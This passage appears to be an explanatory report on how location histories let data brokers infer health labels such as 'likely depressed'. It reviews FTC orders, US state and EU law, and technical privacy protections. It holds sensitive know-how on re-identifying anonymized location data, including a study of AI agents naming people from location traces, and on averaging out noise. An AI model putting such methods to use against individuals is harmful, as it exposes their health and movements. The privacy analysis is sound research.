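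The order doesn't ban Kochava from using data about sensitive places, which is a bigger gap for health labels. Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, whose three authors include two former FTC officials, warns that a broker can analyse such data and act on the result without selling the data. The broker could, for example, put Ruth in a segment and use that to choose which offers or prices she sees. The article also says the order dropped childcare sites from the protected places, but the definition the article reprints still includes them.

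The article's third criticism is that Kochava can set its own deletion dates without tying them to the purpose of the data. The order bans indefinite storage only for new types of information. Ferguson had already doubted that such schedules achieve much. A company whose business is selling data could justify keeping it for decades because someone might buy it one day.

The Gravy and Kochava orders also have a rule for shared buildings that could create false labels. If a building contains a sensitive place and an ordinary one, the broker may link a visit to the ordinary one only. In the Rochester shopping centre with a neurology practice and a wine shop, a broker could lawfully record a patient's appointment as a visit to the wine shop. This would hide the neurology appointment, but a patient who went every week might start to look like a heavy drinker.

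### Would an order stop a depression label?

The FTC's orders mostly protect particular places, so they are poorly suited to labels inferred from patterns of movement. The next table assumes that Ruth agreed to the collection and sale of her location data. Without her consent, the Gravy and Kochava orders would both generally stop the broker from using the data.

| Label and evidence | Gravy order | Kochava order |
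|---|---|---|
| "Kidney disease", from clinic visits | Barred, unless the conversion clause allows it | Broker may make the label; whether it may sell it is unclear |
| "Overweight", from burger restaurants | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Likely depressed", from home stay | Barred, because the broker may not work out where she lives | Allowed |
| "Likely depressed", from location entropy | Allowed | Allowed |

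The Gravy order requires measures to stop the company and its customers from using location data to find a person's home. The rule was presumably meant to prevent stalking and identification, but it also restricts calculating home stay, which requires finding the home first. Location entropy can be calculated without finding the home because it treats every place alike, so a broker could switch to it and keep selling depression labels.

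Whether the order restricts the sale of Kochava's label "kidney disease" depends on whether a diagnosis without coordinates counts as "precise location data". The definition covers data that "may reveal" where a phone has been. "Kidney disease" doesn't reveal a place on its own, as "dialysis clinic visitor" does, but a court might still decide that selling the label defeats the purpose of the order.

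Both orders also exempt coarse data, such as a location within a radius of at least 1,850 feet (about 560 metres), which is too imprecise to identify a clinic in a city. But Saeb and colleagues calculated entropy from clusters of positions with a radius of up to 500 metres, so exempt data could still support much the same calculation.

The consent requirement is therefore the main obstacle to a pattern-based label. Under Kochava's order, express consent must follow a clear notice, separate from the privacy policy, that states what the data is for. A notice that mentioned only "advertising" would be a weak basis for a depression label. However, the order also lets Kochava rely on a looser check that people "specifically consent" to collection, use and disclosure, and it doesn't define that phrase.

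### Washington's law on inferred health data

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects "consumer health data", meaning information that can be linked to a person and identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. The definition explicitly includes precise location data that could reasonably indicate an attempt to get health services, and health information that a company derives from non-health data, "including algorithms or machine learning".

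The second part covers inferences from patterns. Ruth's hours at home become health data when a company processes them to label her "likely depressed", but not while a weather app only stores them. In an example from the state attorney general's guidance, a shop calculates a pregnancy score from purchases, and the score is health data even though the list of purchases isn't.

A company needs consent to collect or share consumer health data, unless it needs the data to provide something the person requested. To sell the data, the company needs a separate signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year. The Act also prohibits companies from using virtual boundaries within 2,000 feet of a healthcare facility to track people seeking care, collect their health data or send them health-related advertisements. Individuals can sue over violations, which they can't do under the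 FTC Act.

The Act doesn't protect people in their role as employees, so it wouldn't help if Ruth's employer drew conclusions from a timekeeping app. It exempts data covered by some federal laws, including the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It is also hard to enforce, because a label that exists only inside a company's system leaves few traces. Someone might prove that an app sent coordinates to a broker but not that the broker inferred an illness from them.

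### State bans on selling precise locations

Several states have gone beyond requiring consent and banned the sale of precise geolocation data. In May 2026, Zweifel-Keegan counted Maryland, Oregon and Virginia, and expected Connecticut to be the fourth. Connecticut's governor signed the bill on 27 May, according to Proskauer. By the end of October, The Gilmer Mirror listed six states, including Delaware and New Jersey.

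Unlike the FTC's orders, these bans protect every place, including burger restaurants and homes. A broker that can't buy coordinates can't calculate entropy from them. But a ban on sales doesn't stop a company from making its own labels from data it collects itself. The bans also typically define "precise" as within a radius of 1,750 feet, so coarser data can still be sold.

States differ in whether their bans on selling data cover health labels. Maryland prohibits the sale of all sensitive data, including data that a company uses to identify someone's health status, so a broker couldn't avoid the law by selling the label "kidney disease" without the coordinates. Oregon bans the sale of precise geolocation and of data about children under 16. Health labels in Oregon fall under the ordinary rule for sensitive data, which allows a company to process them if the person consents.

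Advertisers have lobbied against such bans. In California they got the result they wanted, at least for now, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1542 on 27 September 2026. The bill, which Newsom said went "a step too far", would have blocked the sale and sharing of location and other sensitive personal data.

California law already treats inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask to see their data are generally entitled to these inferences, even if the company generated them internally. The law also lets people limit the use of sensitive data, including precise location, when a company uses it to infer their characteristics. In principle, Ruth could obtain her kidney disease label, ask the broker to correct or delete it, and restrict further labelling.

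In practice, she might not succeed. Only 9% of data brokers comply with the law's rights to see, correct and delete personal data, according to a Stanford University study that The Gilmer Mirror cites. The figure doesn't show how serious the other brokers' failures were, but it suggests that many requests would be mishandled in some way.

California has tried to make the right to deletion easier to use with an online system that sends a single request to every registered broker. Connecticut must set up a similar system by July 2028, according to Proskauer. With either system, people don't need to know which brokers have their data, but brokers that haven't registered won't receive the request.

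### How European law treats an inferred illness

Unlike HIPAA, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly all companies that handle personal data about people in the EU. It gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health data, which companies may process only under an exception. For a data broker, the only realistic exception is usually the person's explicit consent.

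The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted special-category data broadly. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. A name isn't special-category data, but a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The Court ruled that publishing data that can reveal a sensitive fact by comparison or deduction counts as processing special-category data.

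In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a later case about Facebook's tracking of visits to other websites and apps, the Court held that the protection doesn't depend on whether the sensitive information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. The false label "kidney disease" is therefore health data about Ruth under the GDPR, though philosophers may doubt that a mistaken belief invades her privacy.

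In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court ruled that customers' orders for non-prescription medicines, placed with a pharmacy through Amazon, were health data even if the medicines were only probably for the customer. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had thought the link to any one customer's health too hypothetical for the orders to count. By the Court's reasoning, a record that ties Ruth to a dialysis clinic could be health data even though the patient is her father.

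None of these cases involved a location history, and how far their reasoning extends is unclear. Deducing someone's orientation from a partner's name takes one step, while inferring depression takes weeks of coordinates and a model that may do little better than chance. If data counted as health data whenever software might guess an illness from it, almost every location history would qualify, and a taxi app might need explicit consent to store its routes. If the protection began only when someone produced a label, a broker could collect and sell the same history under the ordinary rules. The broker that labels Ruth "likely depressed" is processing health data on either reading.

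Broad rules haven't kept European location data off the market. In 2024 the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk reported that a US broker had given them 3.6 billion location records from phones in Germany as a free sample.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited special protection to data that directly reveals something sensitive, which would have undone much of C-184/20. The published proposal dropped that change, but would still help a company argue that data isn't personal if the company itself can't reasonably identify the people in it. Brokers that hold only advertising identifiers might use this argument, although others can often link those identifiers to names. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree before the changes become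 law.

### Seeing, correcting and objecting to a label

If Ruth lived in the EU, she could ask a broker for all the personal data it held about her, and ask where the data came from and who had received it. This right of access is broader than the right to data portability, which regulators don't apply to inferences.

Ruth could also ask the broker to correct mistakes. This should work for "kidney disease", which is a factual claim, but "likely depressed" is harder to correct. European regulators' guidance on profiling gives the example of a patient whom a computer places in the group most likely to get heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily wrong if the patient never gets it, because it only stated a probability. The patient can add a statement to the file, for example one based on a better test. Ruth could add that she had spent the weekend painting a bedroom.

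The right to object is the strongest of the three when a company uses a label for advertising. If she objects, the company must stop using her data for that purpose, including for profiling, and she doesn't have to give a reason. The company can sometimes keep using her data for other purposes if it has compelling grounds.

The GDPR also restricts important decisions made entirely by software, especially those based on health data. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling could also cover a broker's health score that largely determined whether an insurer accepted someone, even if an employee of the insurer formally made the decision.

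People can claim compensation under the GDPR for distress they can prove. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings and linked one man to a party he found offensive. He said the estimate had upset him and asked for €1,000, although the postal service hadn't passed it on to anyone. The Court of Justice ruled in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach of the GDPR doesn't automatically entitle someone to compensation, but that the harm doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Ruth could bring a claim over a hidden label that had never affected a decision if she could show that learning about it had harmed her.

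### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt think these rights leave inferences with less protection than other personal data. They cite a 2014 Court of Justice ruling on applicants for Dutch residence permits who had asked to see the legal analysis in their files. The court held that the facts in the analysis were personal data but the analysis itself wasn't. In a later case, it treated an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers as personal data, but said the right to correction doesn't let candidates change wrong answers after the exam. Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that European data protection law has many rules on how companies collect data but too few on how they evaluate people.

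Their proposed right would apply to "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify, and which companies use for important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

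Before using the label "likely depressed", an insurer would have to justify treating time at home as evidence of illness, explain why a guess about mood should affect the price of a policy, and publish test results showing how reliable the label is. The person could then challenge the inference as unreasonable. Müller and colleagues' national model barely beat chance, so it should fail the reliability requirement. A perfectly accurate model would meet that requirement but could still fail the other two, so the right could also protect people who are labelled correctly.

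One objection is that "acceptable" has no agreed meaning. This resembles Ferguson's complaint about lists of sensitive characteristics. Many people would accept a clinic using time spent at home to decide whom to call and reject an insurer using it to set a premium, but companies would need to know in advance which of the many uses in between are acceptable. Regulators could publish rules for common uses, though these would lag behind new kinds of inference.

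Reliability is also hard to turn into a rule. Most of the depression labels in the earlier illustration were false, but getting the label still tripled the estimated odds that a person had depression. A regulator would have to decide whether to judge the labels by how many are false or by how much they raise the odds. Testing the model would also require people's real diagnoses, so a rule meant to protect privacy could lead companies to collect more medical data. Independent auditors could limit this problem by running the tests on volunteers.

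Companies could object that the explanations would expose trade secrets, a conflict Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge. The Court of Justice has since addressed part of this conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It ruled that a person affected by an automated decision is entitled to a meaningful explanation of how the software used their data. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that interest against the person's. Together with *SCHUFA*, this ruling gives people some of what the proposal would add. But both rulings apply only when there is a decision, and neither requires a company to justify a health label before creating it.

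An American version would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, so a broker could argue that "likely depressed" is an opinion it has a right to express. Laws that require consent before companies collect the coordinates are probably easier to defend than a law that limits which conclusions companies may draw.

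## Technical protections and their limits

The FTC's orders let brokers keep location data they have anonymized, but truly anonymizing it is hard. Other protections limit what data leaves the phone or how long a company keeps it. Several of them would hide Ruth's visits to the dialysis clinic but leave enough information to label her depressed.

### Why removing names isn't enough

A location history without a name still shows where someone sleeps and works. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people, which gave each person's position hourly, to the nearest antenna. Four of these points were enough to single out 95% of people. Someone who knew that Ruth was near the clinic on Monday at 8 a.m., near the church hall on Tuesday evening and at two clients' offices later that week could probably find her record,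 then see where else she had been.

Larger populations and coarser data don't eliminate the risk of re-identification. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, used positions accurate to about a square kilometre and an hour. Their lowest estimate of the risk was 22%, above the 5% that a UN humanitarian data centre considers acceptable.

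Singling out a record reveals a name only if someone can connect the record to other information. That used to take skilled work and often failed. In 2007 a researcher could name only about 5% of 172 drivers from their GPS records and a telephone directory. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) gave AI agents simulated three-week location histories, without names, built around the real home and work addresses of 43 Swiss volunteers. Using only public web pages, the agents correctly named 18 people, or 72% of the 25 whom the researchers judged identifiable. Each attempt cost an average of $2.24 and took 17 minutes.

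The agents also named the wrong person in one case. If that happened with a real history, a stranger's clinic visits would be attributed to that person. The sample was small, and people listed in a public residential register were easier to identify, so the success rate may be quite different elsewhere. Real histories contain noisier readings, which could make identification harder, but they also contain real leisure trips, which could make it easier.

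Some uses of a health label don't require a name. An advertiser can show Ruth ads for kidney treatments using only her advertising identifier, and a delivery app that raises her price already has her account.

### Refusing permission

If Ruth refuses to share her location with a weather app, the app gets no coordinates. This blocks both kinds of inference, but only for that app. Her carrier and the maker of her phone's operating system still have their own records.

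In *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, Leith (2026) decoded the traffic from an iPhone 8. With location services on, the phone sent Apple precise positions, some with the start and end times of a visit. During 27 hours with location services off, the only coordinates it sent were for a city-level weather lookup, but it also sent 97 messages that identified the Wi-Fi access point it was using. If Apple knows where that access point is, each message locates the phone to within tens of metres.

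None of the messages directly identified the user or the phone, but some usage data carried codes that could link a phone's records for at least 106 days. The phone ran iOS 16, so newer models may behave differently. The study provides no evidence that Apple infers people's health from this data.

According to Apple's *Limit precise location from mobile networks*, the iPhone setting that limits how precisely a carrier can locate the phone is on by default with a few networks, including EE in the UK, and anyone with a compatible device and a SIM from a UK or EU provider can turn it on.

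One-time access is a good compromise for apps that need a location only occasionally. Android 17 adds a button that gives an app the phone's precise location for a single session, according to Android Developers' *Redefining location privacy*. If Ruth used the button to find a nearby chemist, the app would learn where she was then but would have no record of her week. Android 17 also shows an indicator whenever a non-system app reads the location. Google released Android 17 in June 2026, initially for Pixel phones, according to GoodBarber, an app-building company.

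Permission settings don't control what happens to coordinates after an app receives them. Radway and colleagues note that Google and Apple require developers to declare how they share data, but neither company can check what happens on a developer's servers.

### Approximate location

iPhones and Android phones can both give an app an approximate location. An iPhone reports a region whose radius is typically about 5 kilometres, according to Apple's 2020 developer talk *What's new in location*. The radius can be a couple of kilometres in a dense city and 10 or more in the countryside. Android used a fixed grid of squares 2 kilometres wide until Android 17, which uses larger areas where fewer people live.

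Approximate location hides which building a person is in. It also stops an iPhone app from detecting when the phone crosses a geofence or comes near a Bluetooth beacon, according to Apple's documentation.

Timing is less well protected. In the 2020 talk, Apple explained that its visit-monitoring tool gives apps accurate times even when the location is approximate. An app could therefore learn that Ruth is somewhere in her part of the city from 7:15 to 11:30 three mornings a week, a pattern that fits either dialysis or a part-time job.

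Software can still label someone as depressed from approximate location, but the label may be less accurate. Suppose the clinic is 2 kilometres from Ruth's home and in the same region, while her clients' offices are in another. Software that treats each region as one place would count her clinic visits as time at home, raising her measured home stay from 70% to 80%. This would make her look more depressed, just as leaving her phone at home during the visits would.

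Approximate location would obscure some other features more than others. *Mobility Patterns and Mental Health During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study from Hong Kong, linked later symptoms to changes in how long people stayed still and how varied their journeys were, but not to how far they travelled. Approximate location would hide much of the variety in journeys within a neighbourhood, but a weekend without longer trips would still be visible.

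### Resetting the identifier and deleting old data

When Ruth resets her advertising identifier, brokers can no longer add records to her old file automatically. They keep that file and any label in it, and can still link it to her new file through her home address. Even if they don't link the two, a month of data under the new identifier includes about 13 mornings at the clinic. A month is also longer than the two weeks of data that several of the depression models used.

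Short retention has a similar weakness. If a company deletes coordinates after seven days, its records always contain three of Ruth's clinic visits. A seven-day limit would hinder depression models more, especially those that compare a person's current behaviour with their usual behaviour. But the company would also have to delete summaries it had calculated, such as time spent at home each week. If it kept the label "kidney disease", deleting the coordinates would only remove evidence that might show the label was wrong.

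Short retention is much more useful against theft. A hacker who broke into a company with a seven-day limit would get a week of Ruth's movements instead of the three years that Gravy offered its customers.

### Deleting visits to sensitive places

A company can keep a list of sensitive places, draw a boundary around each and delete every reading inside it. Some legal orders require brokers to filter their data this way. The method works only for places on the list, so it wouldn't remove the readings from the burger lunch that led to Ruth's "overweight" label.

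Deleting visits can also leave revealing gaps. Primault and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers searched the records of San Francisco taxi drivers for places where the GPS had been off for a long time, such as two hours. The researchers inferred a plausible home in a small neighbourhood for 20 of the 90 drivers. Ruth's record would similarly stop near the clinic at 7:15 and resume there at 11:30, three times a week. Deleting her journeys to and from the clinic as well would make it harder to identify, but the regular gaps would remain.

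Deleting sensitive visits does not prevent pattern-based inference and can strengthen a false label. Deleting Ruth's clinic visits would raise her share of recorded time at home from 70% to 78% and lower her entropy from 0.80 to 0.53.

### Processing on the phone

A phone can analyse its own location history and send a company only the result. This keeps the coordinates private, but if the result is "likely depressed", the company still receives the health label. The protection is much stronger if the result also stays on the phone, for instance in an app that suggests talking to a doctor.

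One compromise is to send categories of place instead of coordinates. Phan and Le (2025) tested this in *From Coordinates to Context*, using data from 48 students at Dartmouth College. They converted coordinates into categories such as home, school and recreation, then used these to predict which days students would report as stressful. The predictions were not statistically distinguishable from those of a model without the privacy protection. An attacker who tried to match the converted data to the right person succeeded only 15% of the time.

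Phan and Le's study appears to be the closest published measurement of how well health can still be inferred after location data is protected. They present the result as a success, since researchers could study stress without knowing where students had been. But it also means that hiding people's locations may do little to prevent inferences about how they feel. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest difference, and it measured stress rather than depression.

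Phan and Le converted coordinates to places on their own server, using maps of two regions that took up less than 3 gigabytes. A phone that doesn't store such a map may have to send its coordinates to another party to look up what is there. Leith found that the iPhone software that learns its owner's routines sent precise coordinates to Apple and received a street address.

Phones can also train a shared model by sending model updates instead of their data. Phan and Le note that attackers can sometimes reconstruct private data from these updates. Even without such attacks, a company could use the finished model to label people who had no part in training it.

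### Adding noise to each position

A phone can also move each position by a random distance before reporting it. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, proposed a way to measure how much protection this gives. A method satisfies ε-geo-indistinguishability if, for any two places x and x′ and any set of possible reports Z:

P(report in Z, if the person is at x) ≤ e^(ε × distance from x to x′) × P(report in Z, if the person is at x′)

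The closer two places are, the more similar the reports they produce must be. A smaller ε gives more protection. Andrés and colleagues use ε = ln 4 per 200 metres, which means any report is at most four times as likely from one place as from another 200 metres away.

To achieve this, the phone shifts the reported position in a random direction by a random distance r, which has probability density ε²re^(−εr). The average distance is 2/ε. Here ε is 1.386 ÷ 200, or 0.00693 per metre, so the average is about 289 metres. The reported position is within 690 metres of the true position 95% of the time, and within a kilometre 99.2% of the time.

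Suppose a gym is 200 metres from Ruth's clinic, and the offices are 6 kilometres from her home. The next table shows the most that one report can change the odds between two places.

| Two places Ruth might be | Distance | Largest change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic or the bakery next door | 20 m | 1.15 times |
| The clinic or the gym | 200 m | 4 times |
| The clinic or her home | 2 km | About a million times |
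| Her home or the offices | 6 km | About a billion billion times |

If a broker thought Ruth was equally likely to be at the clinic or the gym, one report could raise the probability of the clinic to at most 80%. It would reveal almost nothing about whether she was at the clinic or the bakery. But a typical report would leave no real doubt about whether she was at home or at the offices, so the broker could still tell how far she travels.

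An analyst who knew about the noise could also still estimate her time at home by using a larger circle around it. The 60-metre radius that Laiou and colleagues used would catch just 7% of the reports sent from home and give a home stay of about 5%. Counting every report within a kilometre of her home as "at home" would give about 69%, close to the true 70%.

Total distance, which had the most reliable link with depression in the pooled studies, would be harder to measure. A phone lying on a kitchen table would seem to jump several hundred metres between reports, so its owner might appear to be travelling all night. Software could reduce this error by ignoring small movements, but it would then miss short walks.

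An app can still be useful when the phone adds noise to its location. In an example from Andrés and colleagues, someone in Paris wants to find restaurants within 300 metres. The phone sends a randomly shifted position, asks for restaurants within about a kilometre of it, and discards those more than 300 metres from the person. The larger search has a 95% chance of including every restaurant the person wanted, and it requires about 318 extra kilobytes of data.

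### How repeated reports weaken the protection

If the phone adds new random noise to each location report, an observer can average the reports to get closer to the true position, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

| Reports from the clinic | Average error after averaging them |
|---|---|
| One | 289 m |
| One morning, every five minutes (51) | 44 m |
| 13 mornings, three a morning (39) | 50 m |
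| 13 mornings, every five minutes (663) | 12 m |

The third row roughly matches the reporting rate in Gravy's data. After a month, even these sparse reports would place Ruth much closer to the clinic than to the gym. With reports every five minutes, the remaining error would be small enough in many areas for someone to identify the right building.

Andrés and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens from ε to nε over n independent reports. With three reports from the same place, the limit on the odds between the clinic and the gym rises from 4 to 64 (4³). The people who visit a clinic most often, including patients having regular treatment, therefore get the least protection.

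One way to prevent an observer from averaging out random noise is to choose a displaced position for each place once and reuse it on every visit. The observer can still see that the person keeps returning somewhere. Apple avoids the averaging problem by assigning the phone to a fixed region, and told developers that random noise alone was "not that secure".

Another approach protects the whole history at once. Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026) report in *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* that protecting each position separately works only for short histories. *INTACT* (2025) describes a method called Promesse, which changes a history so that the person seems to move at a constant speed. This erases stay points, including those at home, so software can't calculate home stay or entropy in the usual way. It would also ruin the history for a clinic monitoring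 a patient's depression. The altered history might still show a route to the clinic, but not a four-hour stop there.

### Protecting a dataset doesn't protect everyone it describes

Companies and researchers can also publish statistics or invented histories instead of real ones. Differential privacy, the idea on which geo-indistinguishability is based, limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. It doesn't stop people from applying the result to someone else. In a well-known example given by Andrés and colleagues, someone who knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height once that average is published, whether or not she was in the data. Similarly, a depression model could still label Ruth even if its training perfectly protected the volunteers' privacy.

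Invented histories can leak information about the real people whose data trained the software. Bouras and colleagues tested whether an attacker with full access to a model could tell if a particular history had been in its training data. The attack did no better than chance on three of the four models, but reached an AUC of 0.70 on the fourth. If all the training histories came from dialysis patients, finding someone's history among them would reveal that the person had kidney disease.

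### Comparing the protections

The next table covers each protection on its own. Direct measurements of health labels are scarce, so the entries follow from how the methods work, except for Phan and Le's test of stress predictions.

| Protection | Visit-based inference, such as "kidney disease" | Pattern-based inference, such as "likely depressed" |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names | Still possible, and others can often restore the name | Still possible, and others can often restore the name |
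| Refusing permission | Blocked for that app, but not for the carrier or operating system | Blocked for that app, but not for the carrier or operating system |
| Approximate location | Mostly blocked, though visit times may remain | Less accurate, and may overstate time at home |
| Resetting the advertising identifier | Possible again after a few visits | Possible again after about two weeks |
| Deleting visits to sensitive places | Blocked for listed places, unless gaps reveal them | Still possible, and may overstate time at home |
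| Keeping data for only a week | Still possible for regular visits | Harder, especially for changes over time |
| Processing on the phone | Blocked only if the label stays on the phone too | Blocked only if the label stays on the phone too |
| New noise for each report | Hard from one report, easier with every visit | Time at home and travel range remain readable |
| Smoothing away stops | Mostly blocked, though the route may give a place away | Home stay and entropy mostly blocked, but distance remains |
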